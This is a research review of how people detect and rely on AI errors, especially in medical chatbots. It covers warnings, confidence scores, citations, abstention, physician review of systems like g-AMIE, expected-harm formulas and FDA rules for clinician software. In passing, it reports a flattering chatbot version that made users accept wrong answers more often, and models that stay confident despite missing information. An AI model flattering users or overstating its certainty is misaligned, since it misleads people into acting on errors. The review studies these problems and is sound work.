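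In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using chatbots to get something done. They distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance but few measured suspicion, so it is often unclear whether a fall in reliance came from successful checks or from general distrust.

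### General warnings

Many chatbots carry a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is easy to add and should prompt readers to check. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the ChatGPT warning took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who did not. When Spearing and colleagues drew people's attention to where information came from, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them about as much as before.

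*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons why warnings fail. People who see the same warning under every answer stop noticing it. They may also take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the answer more.

More specific warnings look more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, those people became better at catching its errors and at knowing when to rely on it, in three kinds of task. For example, a parent warned that a chatbot often gets children's doses wrong would know when to ring a pharmacist. But someone has to discover the pattern of errors first, and it may change with the next model.

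### Stated confidence and expressions of doubt

A confidence score should show readers which answers to check, much as a margin of error on Hawk-Eye's graphics would show which tennis line calls were doubtful. This works only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones and readers understand what the scores mean.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they understood confidence scores in conflicting ways. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to.

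Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence indicator, sources or neither. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Both kinds of indicator had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Someone asking about a headache at home may never learn whether the answer was correct, so the first impression matters more there than it did in the experiment.

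More detailed scores do not seem to solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty score, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

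People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no score, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as confirmed. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also searched the web and opened links less, apparently relying on the scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

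Expressions of doubt in ordinary language can work better, but their effect depends on the wording. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The highlighting made readers warier, but not necessarily better at spotting errors.

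Confidence scores can also be wrong. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on medical questions with missing clinical information and found that they remained highly confident. Users who leave out symptoms, as many did in the trial by Bean and colleagues, may therefore get a confident answer when they most need a warning that it is uncertain.

### Sources and links

A source can give the reader independent evidence, unlike a confidence score. But the reader has to open the source, understand it and notice if it doesn't support the answer.

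Sources can help people tell correct claims from wrong ones when the sources are easy to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot that links each claim to the steps behind it, shown in a floating window. In one experiment, correct claims seemed more accurate to participants with these links than with no explanation. In another, wrong claims seemed less accurate with the links than with computer code or no explanation. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not what people then did. The window also showed exactly how the chatbot had arrived at the claim, whereas a link in a health answer often leads to a long page that the reader has to search.

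Most people don't open the links to an AI answer's sources. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users showed the most interest in sources, but even they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Users were mostly satisfied, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

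In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question, which was wrong half the time, and could look elsewhere. Of the 199, 82 consulted non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Only 1% of those pages came from links supplied by the chatbot, though participants also had a button that opened a web search.

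People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check the chatbot's answers, as were people who thought a question was hard for it. Participants were not detectably more or less likely to check wrong answers than correct ones.

Visiting more ordinary web pages was not associated with better answers either. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results were misleading. One question was which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot answered BlackRock, and a search turned up real investments that met some of the conditions. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to check news articles made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true.

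People who consulted a second AI source answered more accurately overall. But the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right, so the second source seems mainly to have confirmed correct answers. Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They were more likely to agree with its wrong answers than people who used a neutral version with the same factual content.

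A link can also increase trust without making the answer more reliable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its answers about the news, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 98.3%. It also found that how often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. Chatbots can also misrepresent a real source or invent one.

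Even trained readers find it hard to use citations well. In Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatology physicians, those who started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time when they did not. But physicians who started with a correct answer also switched to a wrong one more often when they thought a citation supported it, and this increase was even larger.

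Opening the source seems to help. In a later experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong answers. This suggests that developers should show the relevant passage beside the claim, so that the reader doesn't have to follow a link and find it.

### Explanations that allow a check

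In the same experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, even though seeing how the system reached its answer should help readers spot a bad step. Participants who saw explanations also thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

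To explain such results, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. An explanation can be clear, and even describe the system's reasoning accurately, without letting the person do this.

To check an AI's choice of exit from a maze, a person has to solve the maze, unless the AI also draws its route. Then the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in their experiments and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI when they made a hard task easier to check.

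Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that their headache is probably harmless because it came on gradually and they have no fever. The patient can check both facts, and should object if the headache came on suddenly. But the conclusion also depends on whether those facts are enough to rule out a bleed in the brain, which the patient can't check.

The strongest objection to Fok and Weld is that an explanation can expose an error without making the answer fully verifiable. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained noticeable inconsistencies. A lay reader can spot a contradiction without medical training. But this is a limited form of verification, because it doesn't help when an explanation is consistent but wrong.

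### Withholding an answer

A system that abstains gives no answer when its answer is likely to be wrong. This is appealing for lay users because they don't have to spot those errors themselves. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it withholds 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, readers receive 75 answers with 5 errors. The error rate falls from 20% to about 7%, though readers also lose 10 correct answers. But the system has to recognise its likely errors, and the models tested in *When Confidence Fails* did not abstain when they lacked enough evidence.

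Abstention also changes how people treat the answers they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the decisions. The researchers then compared how often people took the AI's advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

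Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had seen the AI withhold advice took its advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who always received advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the self-rated experts found the advice less mentally taxing when the AI sometimes withheld it.

Most of the difference among self-rated experts seems to come from a decline in the group that received advice every time. When their first answer was wrong, these experts took the advice less and less as the experiment went on, even though it was always sound. Those who had a break from the advice did not show this decline.

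The "experts" in this experiment were people who rated themselves as skilled. Participants' actual performance did not predict how abstention affected them, so an overconfident lay user might react like the self-rated experts. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people reject wrong answers. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would withhold it when its confidence was low.

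When a system withholds an answer, a lay user still has the original problem. Someone who asks about chest pain and reads "No advice available" may conclude that nothing is wrong. If a system declines to answer a health question, its message should at least include who can answer it and how soon to ask them.

### Asking questions first

A system can also collect the facts it needs before it answers. In the *SymptomAI* study, chatbots that did this were more accurate than one that let users lead. An early prototype in *Towards Better Health Conversations* had to ask four to ten clarifying questions before it explained a user's symptoms.

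Asking users more questions does not seem to drive them away. In Tan and colleagues' study of visit preparation, users left about 42% of conversations unfinished, whether they had the guided version or the plain chatbot.

Questions of this kind reduce the number of wrong answers, but they don't show a reader which of the remaining answers are wrong. They do allow one check, because the system can summarise what the user has said and ask for corrections before it draws any conclusion. Patients know when their pain began and whether it came on suddenly, so they can catch errors in the summary even if they can't judge the diagnosis.

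### Answers that nobody can check afterwards

How much these remedies help depends on the question. Someone who asks a chatbot for the time of the last train can check the answer on the operator's website in a minute. A customer can compare a chatbot's account of a refund rule with the published rule, if they think to look. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A link to the exact rule is a good remedy for such errors because checking it takes little more than reading.

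Other answers are hard to check even after the reader has acted on them. Economists distinguish search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge by using them. In 1973 Darby and Karni named a third kind, "credence goods", which buyers cannot judge even after use. Car repairs are a common example, since a driver whose car now runs well may still not know whether it needed the new part. Chen and colleagues describe health care as a standard case.

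Goldman noted that patients can often check a treatment by seeing whether they recover, but recovery doesn't show that they needed the treatment. Suppose 90 of every 100 people with a sore throat recover within a week without antibiotics, and 92 recover with them. If the drug makes nobody worse, 90 of the 92 people who take it and recover would have recovered anyway. All 92 may believe the advice to take antibiotics was right, and none can find out whether they were one of the two people the drug helped.

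Better presentation can do little to help a patient with a sore throat check whether they need a drug. A link can show them what a guideline recommends, but not whether the drug would help their own sore throat. An explanation can make an unnecessary treatment sound sensible. A confidence score is also less informative here, because developers normally test scores against outcomes, and no one observes whether a patient who took the drug would have recovered without it.

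Researchers comparing large groups have far more evidence than a patient reading one conversation, but even that may not be enough. In their hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues showed that the chatbot's effect on testing partly persisted over the following months, but they did not try to determine whether patients were better off overall.

A doctor, like the patient, may not know whether the patient needs a drug, so involving a doctor does not make a credence good checkable. But the doctor knows how such cases usually turn out and can examine the patient. A lay user therefore gains more from having a competent person review the answer than from having it presented better.

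### A clinician between the system and the patient

Google has tested this arrangement with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of its medical chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The chatbot interviews the patient but must not offer an individual diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. At the end, g-AMIE summarises the patient's account and asks for corrections.

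The system then writes medical notes, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, makes any changes, and either approves the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly. The physician can do this after the conversation ends, so nobody has to watch it live.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. A group of early-career doctors and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same rules. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had conducted each interview.

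| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Evaluators rated the overall quality favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

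Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, the same physicians could handle about two-thirds more patients.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably understates what clinicians can do. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and g-AMIE was built for this task.

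The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Evaluators approved of the reviewer's final decision in just half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and their usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately. Sixty scenarios are too few to show how often a reviewer would stop a rare, dangerous error, which may be the main reason to have a reviewer. But the trial provides little evidence that a physician's review made g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate.

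The reviewers also depended on the evidence g-AMIE had collected. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians did. A physician reading the transcript may notice that g-AMIE never asked about a stiff neck, but has to contact the patient to find out whether they have one.

Doctors in ordinary practice may check less carefully than those in a trial. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues) cites a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the physicians failed to find and correct all the errors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty messages unedited. A patient has good reason to trust such a message more than a chatbot's answer because it comes from their doctor, but it still contains the AI's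 errors.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic used AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did suggest possible diagnoses to the patients, while a physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. No physician stopped a conversation, but supervisors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. AMIE's treatment plans, which neither patients nor their doctors saw, were about as safe as the doctors' plans but less practical and less cost-effective.

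The doctors who saw these patients were supposed to read the conversation or its summary first, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported not having had a chance to. Missing this step mattered little because the patients still saw a doctor. But with g-AMIE, the physician's reading is the only human check before the advice reaches the patient.

There is not yet a large trial in real care. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced one in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial, with the US health care provider Included Health, is meant to compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice. To show whether review by clinicians protects patients, such a trial would need to record which wrong answers the clinicians stopped, as well as how many messages they approved.

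## How should a risk assessment account for the reader?

A tool's error rate measures how often it is wrong, but not how often anyone acts on its errors. A risk assessment therefore also has to count the errors that readers catch before anyone acts on them.

### A formula for expected harm

The expected harm per use is the harm from over-reliance plus the harm from under-reliance:

p(1 − c)h + (1 − p)rk

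Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and h is the harm of acting on a wrong output. The reader rejects a share r of the right outputs, and each of these rejections causes a loss of k.

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5%, or 500, are wrong, and that experts catch 60% of the errors while lay readers catch 10%. Experts would miss 200 errors and lay readers would miss 450. At these rates, a developer who turned a doctors' tool into one for patients would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 2.2% just to keep the number of uncaught errors the same.

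Automation bias can remove most of the expert's advantage. If it cuts the expert's catch rate to 20%, 400 errors get through, only 50 fewer than with the lay reader.

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and an expert catches 60% of the wrong ones but rejects a tenth of the right ones. The expert's checking stops 300 errors and discards 950 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong output is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Missing a melanoma is surely that much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, but using a bad suggested wording for a letter may not be that much worse than rejecting a good one. If only 0.5% of the tool's outputs were wrong, the same expert would stop 30 errors and discard 995 right answers, and acting on a wrong output would have to be more than about 33 times as bad.

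The formula assumes that catching an error prevents the harm. A patient who rightly distrusts the answer "probably harmless" but doesn't know whom to ask next may be no better off than one who believes it.

### Published models of human review

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. The second factor plays the same role as 1 − c. The paper applies this model to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. On the paper's assumptions, a faster way to halt trading and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing would have cut it to $45 million. These estimates are rough, but they show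 that a firm can reduce expected harm by making failures less likely or by making them less likely to lead to harm.

Their model has no term for under-reliance. It also leaves the cost of review out of the basic formula, though Srivastava and Sah add it later. A paper on software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), puts that cost into a simple rule. Review is worthwhile only if

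q < 1 − e − m/L

where q is the chance that the output is right, e is the chance of an error remaining after review, m is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. Suppose that 95% of outputs are right and a review costs 2% of the loss from an error. An expert who leaves errors in 2% of outputs is worth employing, because 95% is below 96%. A reader who leaves errors in 4.5% is not, because the limit falls to 93.5%. Adding a reviewer with a low catch rate can thus cost more than it saves.

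Another approach separates a reader's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from their general willingness to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) measures the ability with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(r)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The expert who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right outputs scores about 1.5. A lay reader who rejects 10% of both scores zero, and might as well be rejecting answers at random.

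The distinction between ability and suspicion matters for automation bias. An expert whose catch rate has fallen to 20% may have the same ability as before but be less suspicious, and would then also reject fewer correct outputs, about 80 instead of 950. If the expert still rejects 950, ability has fallen to about 0.4. A reminder to be careful might help an expert who has become less suspicious, but one whose ability has fallen needs better evidence or more practice.

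A sensible reader also becomes less suspicious as a tool improves, because more of the outputs they reject will be right. The catch rate therefore depends partly on the error rate, so a developer who halves the errors can't assume that harm will halve too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer of AI drafts and found that the reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. People may behave differently, but they also have a reason to check less when errors are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

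### When the reader changes the error rate

Srivastava and Sah assume that the way people use a system does not affect how often it fails. This is a poor assumption for lay users, who often leave out facts that the AI needs. If poorer information raised the error rate in the example from 5% to 10%, the lay reader would let 900 errors through instead of 450.

An answer that is right for most people can also be wrong for the person who asked. Advice to fast, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. They used Google's language model, Gemini, to rate the safety of the answers. Given only the conversation, Gemini rated about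 one in five as high-risk. That share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when Gemini was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for that user.

These are a language model's judgements of risk, not records of harm, and the users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site. The judgements are still good evidence that a test with standard questions can understate the error rate. A doctor who asked ChatGPT about fasting would probably mention the patient's ulcer, or at least remember it when reading the answer.

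### Errors that people and AI share

A risk assessment needs more than the reader's average catch rate, because the reader and the AI can miss the same cases for the same reason. A cancer that is faint on a mammogram, for example, is hard for both to see. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' original readings with an AI's reading of the same mammograms for 454 women who had developed cancer in their other breast. The radiologists had found 243 of the cancers, or 53.5%. The AI missed 183. If the errors had been unrelated, the radiologists would have found about 98 of those 183, but they found only 38, or 21%.

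Both missed the other 145, which doctors found by other means, such as ultrasound, MRI or a physical examination. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram. If so, no second reader of the same image could have caught them, and independent evidence from other tests mattered more than another opinion.

Results are similar in the opposite direction, starting from cancers that human readers missed. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, an AI marked the right place in only 3 of 18 mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 45 cancers that the second reader missed, 32 of which the first reader had also missed. The AI had flagged the other 13, but the second reader dismissed the flags.

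Humans and AI models make only some of the same mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, all now old, on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis about 51% of the time. When a model had missed it, they still listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors on 3,957 test questions, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. A person is therefore likely to be a better check than a second AI of similar accuracy.

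Much of this benefit can disappear once the person sees the AI's work. Shi and colleagues had groups of three people answer the questions with and without AI help. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong. When that model suggested possible answers, they were right on only 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the questions the model got right. The comparison was not randomised, but it shows that people can catch fewer of the AI's errors even when their overall accuracy stays about the same.

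One explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. A doctor worried by a blood test may treat an AI's warning as confirmation, although the AI relied on the same test. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), this mistake can make a person do worse with a weak AI than with none. This happens when the person and the AI share a moderate amount of information, and the harm disappears once the AI becomes good enough. If they share a great deal of information, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

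Keeping a person's and an AI's judgements separate improves accuracy overall but doesn't remove shared errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. People who answered correctly and then saw wrong advice from the AI kept their answer 80% of the time. The procedure was still more accurate overall, mainly because the AI was usually right and the second person often confirmed its answer, whereas people who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time.

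Shared errors matter most when the hard cases are also the dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors in the example fall on hard cases, and each does ten times as much harm as one of the other 400. An expert who catches 290 of the 400 and 10 of the 100 still has an average catch rate of 60%. But 72% of the potential harm gets through, rather than the 40% one would calculate from the average. A risk assessment should therefore apply the formula to each kind of case separately and add up the results.

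### Scale

A risk assessment also has to multiply the expected harm per use by the number of uses. If each of the 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week asked one question, and one answer in 10,000 led to serious harm, about 23,000 people would be seriously harmed every week. A hospital tool ten times as dangerous per use, but with only 100,000 uses a year, would seriously harm 100 people a year. These risks are invented, though the difference in scale is real. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a similar example, in which an agency's applications triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half.

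A large total number of failures is a reason to look for much rarer ones, but not a sufficient reason to withhold a tool, because benefits also grow with use. An error that occurs once in a million answers would appear about 230 times a week in the ChatGPT example, but a pre-release test of 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of missing it.

A flaw in a popular tool also reaches all its users at once. Doctors' biases differ from one doctor to the next, and a patient can ask another doctor. Chen and colleagues found that AI models differed widely in their stance on medicines. GPT-4o recommended them without caution more than half the time, unlike the chatbot in the Chinese hospital experiment. A company that replaced one model with another could change the advice given to thousands of patients overnight.

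Using several companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But a company can correct a flaw in its model for everyone with one update, which is impossible with a bad habit shared by thousands of doctors.

### Checks after the reader

Other people can sometimes stop an error that a lay user misses. If a chatbot recommends the wrong prescription drug, a doctor has to prescribe it and a pharmacist has to supply it before the user can take it. If later checks like these stopped 60% of the 450 errors that the lay reader misses in the example, 180 would remain, slightly fewer than the expert lets through.

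But nobody reviews a decision to stay at home. If half of the 450 errors were advice to do nothing, only 225 would reach the later checks, which would stop 135 and leave 315 in total. A risk assessment should therefore count a pharmacist's check as a safeguard only for errors that would reach a pharmacist.

The AI may also influence the people who make these later checks, so a harmful bias could still affect the prescription, as the chatbot's caution did in the Chinese experiment.

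### What would have happened without the tool

To judge whether people are better off with a tool, a risk assessment has to compare the errors that get through with those that would have occurred without it. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 past mammograms to simulate an AI that dismissed low-risk images without a radiologist seeing them. At one setting, the AI would have dismissed 75% of the images, including 223 from women with cancer. But radiologists had originally missed 82 of those cancers, so the AI would have added 141 missed cancers.

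Radiologists had missed 37% of the cancers that the AI would have dismissed, but only 10% of the others. When an AI and a human reviewer tend to make the same errors, the reviewer is less useful, so removing the reviewer does less harm.

The right comparison depends on the reader, because lay people and experts make harmful decisions at different rates without the tool. Suppose a lay person would make a harmful decision in 8% of cases without the tool and 4.5% with it, while an expert would do so in 1.5% without it and 2% with it. The tool helps the lay person and makes the expert worse off, even though the lay person still faces more risk than the expert when both use it.

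The comparison can also differ between two lay users who receive the same answer, since one may have no doctor to ask and the other may cancel an appointment because of the answer. An assessor needs to know roughly how many users are in each position, but a developer may not learn this until the tool is in use.

### What developers can measure before release

| Quantity | Study before release | What remains uncertain |
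|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | Test the tool on messages from the people who will use it, including relevant history | Unusual questions and rare failures |
| Catch rate (c) and rejection of right outputs (r) | Show intended readers a mixture of right and wrong outputs | Whether they stay as careful after months of use |
| Shared errors | Have readers and the AI judge the same cases separately | Changes after an update |
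| Costs (h and k) | Use outcome data from similar decisions, or experts' estimates | Delayed and unreported harm |
| Result without the tool | Include a control group that uses its normal sources | What people do when the decision is real |
| Number of uses and later checks | Make a forecast | Most of the answer |

Measuring a catch rate takes many outputs when a tool is accurate. Researchers need about 92 wrong outputs to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would have to produce about 1,840 outputs to yield that many errors, and one that is wrong 0.5% of the time would have to produce about 18,400. Researchers can insert errors instead, but readers who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work.

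The share of AI errors caught in a test also depends on which readers the developer recruits. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that those sceptical of AI caught its errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. A developer who recruits sceptics would therefore overestimate the share of errors that enthusiastic customers would catch.

To detect shared errors, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that each hospital compare its clinicians with the AI on its own cases before adopting it. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI on 7.5%. If these errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.7% of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong on 1.5%. The clinicians are wrong on a fifth of the cases the AI gets wrong, about twice their usual rate. Amoei and colleagues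 suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as expected by chance.

That test requires many cases. Even if the errors were unrelated, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of confirming that the tool met the limit, and an audit of 20,000 cases would have a 60% chance. Few hospitals could check that many cases against a reliable answer, so they would probably have to pool their data, although this would weaken the argument for testing locally.

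Measuring a model's accuracy on its own cannot replace these studies. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and had them consult either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate when the models answered alone, but the gap shrank to 5 to 9 points when people used them. Users sometimes noticed the weaker model's mistakes, and they often gave either model a less complete question than the benchmark did.

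Knowing how well people did alone was not enough to predict how well they would do with AI either. Chang and colleagues predicted users' accuracy on each question from the model's accuracy and the accuracy of people without AI, but the predictions had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the actual results. Both models are old, and multiple-choice questions are simpler than most decisions. But a benchmark of a newer model still measures only p, usually with complete information, and doesn't test how the reader uses the model's answers.

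Some risk frameworks can account for the reader. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which uses two axes much as the US Food and Drug Administration does, considers the severity and probability of harm and whether someone could detect an error before it did harm. That depends on the reader, since a radiologist may spot an error that a patient could not. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the risk before any safeguards from the risk that remains after them, and gives credit only for tested safeguards. Under that rule, a developer who had never tested whether doctors catch the tool's mistakes would have to assume that they catch none.

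## How do medical regulators treat software for clinicians and for patients?

US device law gives developers more credit for human review than R-BED does. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt from device regulation if it lets them review the basis of its advice, even if no one has measured how many errors they catch. The same software counts as a medical device if it advises patients, but much of the software patients use reaches them without a regulator's review.

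### The US exemption for professionals' software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

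1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
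4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion depends on the type of data the software analyses, regardless of who reads the output. Software like DERM, which analyses photographs of skin, would be a device in the US even if a dermatologist reviewed every label. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a run of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the run is a device. Software can therefore fail to qualify for the exemption even when its output is easy to check. A radiologist with the X-ray in front of them is well placed to check an AI's reading of it, but software that analyses X-rays never qualifies.

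The third criterion depends on who reads the recommendation. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that recommends a specific antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The same function would meet the definition of a device if a company offered it to patients or their caregivers.

The criteria apply to software for any health professional and don't distinguish specialists from generalists. The developer must name the intended users and explain the software in terms they can understand. But in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, emergency doctors followed wrong advice on chest X-rays more often than radiologists did, and a similar gap could well exist among users of exempt software.

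The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and what data they used. It also recommends that the output point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record, which could show a doctor that the software never received a recent blood test. Most of this information is about the software, though, and the doctor still has to get independent evidence from the patient.

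The criterion also concerns what the developer intends and provides, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum for how many of the software's errors doctors must catch. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the CORA system cited its sources, but physicians still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

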